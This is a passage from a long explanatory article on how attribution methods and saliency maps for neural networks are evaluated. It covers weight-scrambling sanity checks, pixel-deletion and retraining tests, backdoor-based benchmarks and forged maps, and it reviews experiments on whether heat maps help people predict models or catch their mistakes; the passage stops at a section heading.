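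The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, failed. Their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than summaries of the paper usually suggest, because on one similarity measure its maps of photographs scored about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

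Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the photographs. This is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no network at all, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the heat maps. They explained the likeness with a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

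$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

where $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In a patch of plain sky, the pattern of ReLUs around every pixel is the same, so every pixel gets the same score. The pattern changes at the outline of the bird, and the outline shows up on the map even if the filter's weights are random.

The bird was still recognisable on the Integrated Gradients maps after several stages of randomising the network, but the signs of the scores were unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

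### Objections to the scrambling test

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, had already objected to an earlier version of this work in *A Note about* (2018). Nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0 whatever the network does, and these shared zeros push the correlation between two maps towards 1. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Multiplying the image's brightness by two different sets of random numbers gives the same correlation, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to 0.

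This defends the scores better than the heat maps, many of which show absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that people look at the picture and not the numbers.

The outcome also depends on the task. A digit is the only thing in a digit image, so even a random network's map may highlight it and be right by coincidence. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built tasks without this problem. In one, each image paired a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, with one from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. With both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, the trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The choice of network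 seems to matter too, since *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the same method to all its detectors but singled out one as failing.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method that printed random dots would get an excellent score, because two sets of random dots have nothing in common. The plain gradient may have passed partly because its maps are speckled. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure after someone scrambles the network's upper layers. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the lake, so it should stay dark on the map.

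Some of these researchers had invented LRP, one of the methods that did badly, but their own evidence did conflict with that result. When they blurred regions of an image and measured how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation and LRP predicted the change much better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did.

I would not take this as a full acquittal.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that only DeepLIFT's maps depended on the weights of the later layers. The junco and chickadee logits differ only in their last-layer weights, so a map that ignores those weights cannot show why one logit is higher. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) accepts that such maps often change little when the weights are scrambled, and proposes that they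 display the input information used in a decision instead of scoring the inputs.

### Removing pixels

Deletion tests damage the picture instead. Software ranks the pixels by score, replaces them from the highest down with some neutral value, and records the output after each step. The faster the output falls, the better the method's deletion score. Insertion runs the other way, starting from a blank image and restoring the highest-scoring pixels first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, from October 2026, still follows the common practice of subtracting one result from the other:

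$$\text{faithfulness} = \text{area under insertion curve} - \text{area under deletion curve}$$

The deletion test fails on the head-and-tail function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ because whichever part the software removes first looks useless. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) raise this objection for any function in which either of two features is enough on its own.

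The neutral value causes more trouble because it can change which method scores best. Suppose a linear model has two pixels, the first with a weight of 4 and a brightness of 0.1, the second with a weight of 1 and a brightness of 0.9. Blacking them out one at a time changes the output by 0.4 and 0.9, so gradient times input ranks them correctly. If the software instead adds random noise averaging 0.5, the changes average 2 and 0.5, and the plain gradient ranks them correctly. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved that the best method for a linear model depends on the alteration in this way. They then scored over 15 methods on a standard image network and found that the deletion ranking depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels.

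Insertion rankings were steadier because of a flaw in the test. It starts from an image made entirely of fill-in, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything the network had trained on. With most fill-ins, the network confidently predicted a class even when none of the photograph was left. Picard and colleagues designed a fill-in that removes information with less distortion, but it does not eliminate the trade-off between the two. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its results over black, mean-coloured and blurred fill-ins, which makes the choice of fill-in less arbitrary but doesn't show that any of the three is right.

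### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that altering images can reduce a network's accuracy largely because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. One network's accuracy fell from 77% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 64%.

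They therefore proposed removing the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, retraining the network from scratch, and then measuring its accuracy. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels, and usually worse. SmoothGrad did no better either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than chance. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

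However, the maps were meant to explain the original network, not the retrained one. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the original network recognised juncos by the head, and the retrained one does equally well from the tail, the test result will wrongly imply that the head was unimportant to the original.

The shape of the removed area also affects retrained accuracy. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph without using a network to choose the pixels. Retrained accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle. In the 2026 version of the paper, blurring the maps improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the map it came from, so a better score doesn't show that a map is more faithful. Hooker and colleagues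 had noticed that their two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may be due to shape.

### Planting the answer

When researchers don't know which features a network relies on, they can train one on data designed to make the answer known. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a network on pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds revealed the label, and the attribution methods successfully highlighted the backgrounds. However, Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also classify them accurately from the animal alone, so the background was not the only correct answer.

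Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned one of two labels to each bird photograph, so that the species didn't help a network predict the label. They then altered part of every photograph with one of those labels, for example by adding a watermark. Any network with near-perfect accuracy had to be using the altered region, so nearly all of the attribution should have fallen there. No method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution inside the region when the region covered 40% of the image. This result is still useful to a developer, since the average pixel inside the region scored over three times as much as the average pixel outside, but it is less useful for determining whether the network used anything else.

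A backdoor is a signal planted by an attacker, who adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and gives them all the same false label. The network learns to output that label whenever an image contains the trigger. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used backdoors to test nine attribution methods in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels of a triggered image with the same pixels from the clean original. If the attribution map had located the trigger, the false label should disappear. The test doesn't require blacking out pixels or retraining the network, because each repaired image is a mixture of two nearly identical pictures.

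Methods based on the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients generally beat Grad-CAM and its relative, whose coarse blobs are poorly suited to fine patterns. Which of the first two groups did better depended on the dataset. More visible triggers were not easier to find. Networks that rely on one small artificial pattern may also be easier to explain than networks that recognise a junco from many overlapping features, so a good result in this test might not apply to other networks.

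### Shifted inputs and forged maps

Changing how software stores an image should not change its explanation. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, took a network that read digits with black stored as 0 and white as 1. They built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. To compensate for a shift $m$, they adjusted the constant $b$ in each unit of the first layer:

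$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks give identical outputs for every image. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation also gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient times input and LRP did not. For example, a white pixel has the value 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, so with a gradient of 2, gradient times input scores it 2 × 1 = 2 in the first and 2 × 0 = 0 in the second. Integrated Gradients gave different maps when the baseline was all zeros, which is a black image in the first network and a white one in the second. It gave identical maps when the baseline was black in both.

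The shift can vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues subtracted a suitable pattern in the first layer to make a hand-drawn cat appear in the gradient-times-input map of a digit, and a checkerboard appear in the Integrated Gradients map even with a black baseline, without changing the predictions. Lerma and Lucas later used a different method to move a Grad-CAM highlight into a corner. Forgeries like these require control of the network, so the main concern is that the system's supplier could make them. Someone who sees only the map and the prediction cannot detect them.

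### When methods and tests disagree

Attribution methods can also produce different maps for the same photograph, even when each map is faithful to the network. Kindermans and colleagues described the methods as "surprisingly divergent and non-overlapping in outcome". Some divergence is expected because the methods measure different things, but a lay user who receives one map will not know that another method would have highlighted something else.

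The tests do not settle which map to prefer, because they disagree as well:

| Method | Weights scrambled (2018) | Pixels removed, network retrained (2018) | Backdoor planted (2024) | Input shifted (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes, as it should | No better than random | Generally beats Grad-CAM | Map stays the same, as it should |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map stays the same | No better than random | Not tested alone | Map stays the same, as it should |
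| Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | No better than random | Generally beats Grad-CAM | Depends on the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes, as it should | Not tested | Usually worse than the others | Not tested |

A developer who wants to find a small artefact would learn most from the backdoor results. Someone checking whether a map reflects training at all should start with the scrambling test. A good result in any column does not justify calling a method faithful in general, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether it predicts that people will understand the network.

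### Radiologists' outlines

In the early 2020s, researchers compared heat maps of chest X-rays with outlines that two radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists drew their own outlines to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods tested, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 24% worse than that of the three radiologists, and 76% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, but it did better than the three radiologists on two of the ten kinds of finding.

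The result for medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most instructive. Given one X-ray with a device and one without, the network would score the one with the device higher 97% of the time. Yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse for a thin tube, or the network may have been using something else in the picture that tends to appear alongside a device, in which case the map could be perfectly faithful to the network.

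Comparing a map with the radiologists' outlines cannot separate these explanations, because the outlines show where the finding is, not what the network used. If a network detects pneumonia from a hospital tag, a faithful map will score badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat agreement with human judgement only as evidence of plausibility. Agreement is still a reasonable measure for a radiologist who wants the software to point at the lesion.

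### Vision transformers and language models

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks, the older design for images. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Picard and colleagues compared 11 fill-ins on 14,000 explanations for their convolutional network, then repeated the work on a vision transformer and found the same instability in deletion rankings. This happened even though transformers in principle allow cleaner removal, since one can drop a patch instead of painting over it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the scrambling test to a transformer designed to be interpretable. The transformer's maps changed greatly, which the paper takes as a sign that they show what the model sees. Given Binder and colleagues' result about random dots, that inference needs more support.

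*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) raises a further doubt about insertion scores. A high score shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the output along one series of altered images. The network may still compute that output differently inside than it did with the whole photograph. To check this, the paper optimises maps directly for the score and then inspects the hidden computation.

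For language models, the usual test removes or masks the highest-scoring tokens. *Jacobian Scopes* used a test of this sort for its 2026 comparisons. Text with missing words is as unnatural as a photograph with blacked-out patches, and a different replacement might change the ranking of methods, as it does for images.

Single-token scores also miss relations between words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, both of which mention someone called Rodney. The match between the two mentions supports the verdict. Deleting either one breaks the match, so a deletion test would attribute the whole effect to each "Rodney", and a heat map that highlighted both would not show that the model had connected them.

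## Experiments on predicting a model from its heat maps

Researchers most often use forward simulation to test whether heat maps help people. They show participants some inputs with the model's outputs and heat maps, then count how many of the model's outputs participants predict correctly on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes this from counterfactual simulation, in which participants predict what the model would do with an altered version of an input they have already seen explained.

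### How people can predict a model without understanding it

People can score well in forward simulation without understanding the model. If a bird classifier is right 95% of the time, a birdwatcher who ignores the maps and names each bird correctly will predict about 95% of its outputs. Researchers often deal with this by choosing test images so that the model is wrong on half of them, which cuts the birdwatcher's score to 50%.

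A heat map shown during the test can also reveal the model's prediction. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) imagine an attribution method whose map only encodes the model's output. A participant who saw this map during the test would get a perfect score and learn nothing about how the model works. They therefore showed maps only with the training images, and let participants look back at those images during the test so that their scores would not depend on memory.

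### Noticing a feature without predicting the output

In 2018, a team introducing a rival, concept-based method tested whether people could tell from heat maps if a network relied on a picture or its caption. The team trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption printed at the bottom, which was often wrong in some training sets. They determined which one each network relied on by removing the captions and checking whether its accuracy fell. Fifty online workers then looked at sets of four photographs with maps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

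The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. For one network that relied mainly on the picture of the cab, they thought the caption mattered more. Printed letters have many sharp edges, which heat maps tend to pick out, so captions may have been an unusually hard case.

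Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, had 64 people with technical backgrounds predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP heat maps of those 12. Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and the others 55.1%. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction out of 14. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 71%.

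The maps did affect what people noticed. When Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network was sensitive to, 84% of the features listed by those with maps were things a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or a saddle. Among those without maps, the figure was 55%, and they more often mentioned the background, colours or image quality. The researchers worried that maps might distract users from properties such as contrast, which can affect the output but have no particular location to highlight. Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy, expecting it to be right in 67% of cases when it was right in 43%.

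Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only photographs that the network had misclassified. They showed online workers a photograph and its correct label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked them to pick the algorithm's answer from five options. Workers chose correctly 73% of the time with heat maps and 81% without them. Because many people had worked in both conditions, and the conditions used different photographs, Shen and Huang ran a stricter version with separate groups of workers who saw the same 200 photographs. The maps lowered accuracy again, from 73% to 63%.

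These scores are high because the four wrong options were picked at random from 1,000 classes, and the right answer was often the one that most resembled the photograph. When the network had confused two similar-looking things, workers without maps found its answer 84% of the time, and workers with maps only 66%. The maps may have distracted people from a comparison they could have made at a glance. Each worker in the map group also saw five maps at once, from three different methods. The experiments are therefore good evidence that showing several heat maps together can make people's predictions worse, but weaker evidence about the effect of a single well-chosen map.

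### A bias, two kinds of leaves and two kinds of foxes

Colin and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. In the third, a network trained on 1,000 classes had to distinguish kit foxes from red foxes, which it often confused. They recruited 1,150 online workers and analysed responses from about 240 for each task, roughly 30 in each of eight groups. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the network's output for seven new ones.

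One group saw no maps. Another saw maps computed from the photographs alone, without the network, in case the mere presence of a map made people try harder. These are the average scores over the three rounds:

| What participants saw in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Maps unrelated to the network | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |
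| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Covering parts of the image | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |

Grad-CAM's 20-point gain in the husky task is large for this literature. SmoothGrad and covering parts of the image also helped significantly. Heat maps suit this task because people who see that the bright area is on the snow know what the network is using. The leaf result is harder to dismiss. People with no training in botany learned to predict the network better when shown the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, presumably because the maps drew their attention to the veins or edges of the leaves.

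No method helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues checked whether the maps for this task were less faithful or more complicated than the others, but neither explained the failure. They also measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This result is the experimental basis for Fel's remark that attributions reveal *where* but not *what*. But the study had only three tasks, so some other difference between them could have produced the correlation.

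### Features that already have names

If heat maps fail because they show where the important pixels are but not what they represent, attributions should work better for tabular data, where every feature has a name. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested this kind of data with 335 online participants, who predicted how a model would classify wines, incomes or types of forest from five features each. One group saw no attribution scores, a second saw SHAP or LIME scores for and against each label, and a third saw only the scores in favour.

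People who could see both positive and negative scores while predicting the model's output did significantly better than people who saw none. This is weak evidence of understanding, since they could mostly add up the bars on each side and pick the larger total. More interestingly, when no scores were shown, participants who had trained with them generally still did better than those who had never seen them, although the details varied between datasets. They had learned something about the model that they could apply to new cases.

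Bin Rawshan and colleagues also had 20 students think aloud while they did the task. All the students who saw positive and negative scores eventually added them up. Those who saw only positive scores tried several strategies, and some looked for patterns in the scores while ignoring the features' values. One student thought a wine was "type 1" whenever its acidity mattered more than its alcohol. This rule is unreliable because a feature's importance depends on its value. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that heat maps which drop negative scores may be harder to interpret for the same reason.

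This success is limited to people who already understood the display, because another 165 people failed the comprehension questions and never entered the main study. The display also had only five named features, far fewer than the 40,000 pixels in an image heat map.

### When the map is known to be correct

An experiment with real attribution methods cannot easily separate the effect of a map's faithfulness from that of its appearance, because Grad-CAM's blobs and the plain gradient's speckles differ in both. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by replacing the network with an invented "AI". It followed a rule they chose, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined its answer.

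Each input was a jagged line of 200 points. The researchers generated it from random steps, then added either a peak, which made it Class A, or a valley, which made it Class B. The peak or valley was 30 points wide and could be anywhere on the line. Because the random steps produced other peaks and valleys of about the same size, people could not easily find the added one by eye. A heat map over the line highlighted its position. Even a fully correct map showed only that position, so participants had to work out from the highlighted stretch what distinguished the two classes.

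Baer and colleagues made a map less correct by sliding the highlighted region sideways. At 70% correctness, the region covered 21 of the 30 relevant points and 9 irrelevant ones next to them. The colours, smoothness and small amount of added noise were the same at every level of correctness.

The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 reported a technical background. Each was assigned at random to one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. The maps stayed on the screen throughout but could not reveal the answer, because the position of the highlighted region was unrelated to the class. Random guessing would give an accuracy of about .5.

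| Correctness of the maps | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data fit both a drop of almost 15 percentage points and no drop. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%. Baer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further errors in the map no longer matter. But accuracy at 70% was only about four points above chance, so it had little room to fall further.

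The averages don't show how unevenly participants performed. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others stayed close to chance. Someone tossing a coin would get 16 or more about once in 170 attempts, so these 23 had almost certainly learned something. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15. Worse maps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

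Baer and colleagues could not establish why 28 people scored below 16 despite having perfect maps, a simple rule and 20 rounds of feedback. When asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across the four groups, including 6 with fully correct maps, described only the heat map, writing for instance that the AI "focused on the hot areas". These participants may never have examined the line underneath.

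The answers to that question also show that people can predict a model well without correctly describing its rule. Of the 23 good predictors with fully correct maps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something wrong and 2 reported no pattern. Wrong answers included the overall trend of the line and the location of the highlighted area. Some of these people may have learned to respond to the right shape without being able to put it into words, and short written answers are hard to classify (the two researchers who sorted them initially disagreed about 27 of the 200). Still, being wrong about the rule could matter to someone affected by a decision. For example, a loan applicant who can predict a bank's decisions but is mistaken about the reason may spend a year improving the wrong thing.

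Participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their accuracy. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With maps that were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although that group did hardly better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the maps were fully correct (between .28 and .43), and mostly almost not at all at lower levels of correctness. A company that surveys its users about whether its heat maps make sense would therefore learn least when the maps are bad. Participants did seem to judge completeness well. Even with fully correct maps, fewer than 35% agreed that the explanations were complete, and the maps did leave out the difference between a peak and a valley.

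The study had no group without maps. Since the important stretch was hard to find by eye, such a group would probably have scored near .5, which would mean fully correct maps helped. But the experiment cannot show whether people at 55% did badly because their maps were uninformative or because the maps misled them.

The experiment also used constructed maps, not maps computed from a network. Their only major error was a sideways shift, whereas real methods can scatter their scores, copy edges or miss a feature entirely. Nobody knows where Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients would fall on this scale of correctness. The task was deliberately unfamiliar, and participants saw only an unlabelled line, whereas a radiologist looking at a bright patch on an X-ray has some idea of what might be there. The invented AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether people can learn from a faithful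 map of a model that makes mistakes.

### Do faithfulness scores forecast human success?

Developers usually choose between attribution methods by their scores on automatic tests. Colin and colleagues compared the deletion scores of their six methods with how much each had helped people, and found no positive relationship. If anything, the methods with better scores helped slightly less. Faithfulness may matter little to users, or deletion may measure it badly, as its sensitivity to the choice of fill-in would suggest. Baer and colleagues controlled the maps' correctness directly and found that people did much better with correct maps, which favours the second explanation, at least for large differences in correctness.

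Other automatic scores have not done much better. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) tested whether three measures of how well maps locate objects predict the accuracy of people who used the maps to help classify images. The highest correlation was 0.22.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, showed 62 online workers photographs of faces with only the highest-scoring pixels visible, and asked whether each face was happy or angry. Workers did best with the pixels chosen by Guided Backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the plain gradient. When a network classified the same masked faces, the methods had no consistent ranking. But the workers were identifying the emotion, not predicting the network's output. Guided Backpropagation draws crisp outlines even when most of a network's weights are random,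 and outlines help people recognise a smile. The workers' ranking therefore probably reflects how plausible the heat maps look more than how well they help people understand the network.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME on user ratings, user performance and seven automatic scores. About 170 graduates in information and communication technology took part. For each of 12 image classes, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and judged which of six further images it would get right.

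Guided Backpropagation came first on four of the seven automatic scores, but people did best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20 with Guided Backpropagation and 21 with LIME. They misjudged 37% of the individual images with Grad-CAM and about 40% with the other two, while guessing would misjudge 50%. Participants trusted the three kinds of map equally and were equally satisfied with them. Part of Grad-CAM's small advantage may come from its presentation, since its colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, while the Guided Backpropagation maps had no photograph behind them. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the methods helped.

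Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better automatic scores. Of 21 combinations of score and method, 12 showed a significant relationship. Better scores were associated with better estimates in 5 of these and with worse estimates in the other 7. The most promising score was the share of a map that falls on the labelled object, which was associated with better estimates for both Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. However, these results come from only 12 classes, and a class with large, clear objects might both get better scores and be easier to judge.

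Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have begun using language models as participants. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used four language models as simulators, which had to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifier was wrong on half of each test set, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, simulators that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding LIME scores or other explanations changed their predictions little.

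Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1" did not solve the problem. An explanation that Poché and colleagues had designed to be worthless then scored best, because it revealed which class each label stood for. They recommend including such an explanation in every comparison of this kind and testing on even more of the classifier's mistakes.

The same difficulty could affect experiments with people, even when the model is wrong on half the test images. If a chickadee's cheeks are in deep shadow, both the model and the participant may mistake it for a junco. The participant could then correctly predict the model's answer without having learned anything from the map.

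## Experiments on catching mistakes and spurious signals

Someone who cannot predict a network's output may still be able to catch its mistakes. If a network labels a photograph "junco" and the heat map is brightest on an empty branch, a birdwatcher has reason to check the label. If the heat maps for many X-rays highlight a hospital tag, an engineer has reason to check the training data. Researchers can test both uses by measuring whether people make better decisions with the maps than without them.

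### Judging one answer at a time

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* reports a 2021 experiment in which 320 lay people accepted or rejected a network's labels. About half judged photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection of 1,000 everyday classes, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the network's confidence score. The researchers chose the images so that only a third of the labels were right. The network had misclassified another third, and the rest were adversarial images, altered almost invisibly to make the network fail.

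Some participants also saw a heat map, either from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of an image that gives the label the highest confidence. Others saw a map from a separate program that marks the most prominent object and does not use the classifier. Another group instead saw the three training images from the predicted class that the network treated as most similar to the photograph. The researchers left out the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP because a pilot study led them to consider those maps too noisy to be useful.

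| Shown with the label and confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the maps made no clear difference. Similar images did significantly better than Grad-CAM. When the network called a bee-eater a "lorikeet", three photographs of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heat map would often just highlight the main object, whether the label was right or wrong.

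On the dog images, people did significantly worse with either Extremal Perturbation or the similar images than with no explanation. They also did slightly worse with Grad-CAM, but that drop could easily be chance. None of the dog scores is impressive, because two thirds of the labels were wrong and a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

The explanations made people more willing to agree with the network. On unaltered dog photographs, half of which had the right label, people accepted 67% of the labels without an explanation and 73% with Extremal Perturbation. With the explanation, they accepted 79% of the right labels rather than 75%, but caught only 32% of the wrong ones rather than 42%. The pattern was the same for adversarial dog images, where every label was wrong. The paper's averages imply that people rejected about 68% of these labels with only the confidence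 score, 65% with Grad-CAM, and just under 60% with either Extremal Perturbation or examples of similar images. A map that covers a broad area of a dog's body doesn't show which feature distinguishes its breed from a similar one, and a photograph of a nearly identical breed helps little more.

The maps look more useful if one reweights the results to match how often each kind of unaltered image occurs in the full ImageNet collection. With this weighting, accepting a label whenever the network's confidence passed a fixed threshold would be right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw a map were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the map that ignores the network also improved accuracy. The maps may have helped people by pointing out the main object, which doesn't explain the network.

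After the same reweighting on dogs, people with maps score below the network alone (81.1%), and people with similar images score slightly above it (82.9%). The similar images hurt in the original test but help here because people who see them tend to accept the network's labels, most of which are now right. An explanation's effect on decisions can therefore depend on how many mistakes there are to catch.

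The researchers also tested 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning on ImageNet. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68%, and the six who used similar images averaged 77%. These groups are tiny, and the study had no expert group without explanations, but the result doesn't suggest that Grad-CAM works better for people who know how it is computed.

### When people ignore a bad map

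In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) tested whether a good heat map helps people use a network's prediction and whether a bad one makes them less likely to rely on it. They asked 1,058 online workers to guess people's ages from photographs. Some guessed alone, some saw the network's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a heat map.

The predictions always came from the same fairly accurate network, but the maps varied in quality. The good ones were made by applying Integrated Gradients to that network, and they mostly marked the eyes and the lines on the face. A second set came from a network that Chu and colleagues had trained on photographs whose background brightness indicated the person's age, so these maps often highlighted the wall behind the person. A third set was random blobs around the edge of the picture.

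People guessing alone were wrong by 10.0 years on average, and people who saw the prediction were wrong by 8.4. The average error was 8.0 years for people who also saw the good map, 8.5 with the map from the flawed network and 8.7 with the random map. None of these differences between maps was statistically significant. Chu and colleagues had enough participants for a 93% chance of detecting a one-year difference, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Another group saw no map but received the predictions from an "AI" with a picture and the name Pat. Their average error was also 8.0 years.

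Bad maps did not significantly reduce people's trust in the network, measured by how close their guesses were to its predictions, even when those predictions were poor. Participants rated the random maps 4.7 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, not far below the 5.4 they gave the good ones. Some participants noticed the problem, including one who wrote that the network had done a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

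That participant had a point, because the predictions came from a decent network, and anyone who rejected them because of the random blobs would probably have guessed worse. The experiment is good evidence that people don't treat an absurd map as a warning, but weaker evidence that they should have done so here, since the maps were unrelated to the predictions.

The good maps may have failed for the simpler reason that a bright patch on a wrinkle doesn't show how many years the wrinkle should add to an age estimate. People need that number, since most already know that wrinkles matter.

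A study of professionals working with tables of data had similar results. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes the study, which was run with the financial company Feedzai and tested fraud analysts on real online purchases whose outcomes were known. LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter all failed to improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the prediction alone. SHAP and LIME scores for named features did help people predict a model's output in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' 2026 experiment, but being able to do that evidently doesn't guarantee better decisions about the cases the model is meant to judge.

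### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

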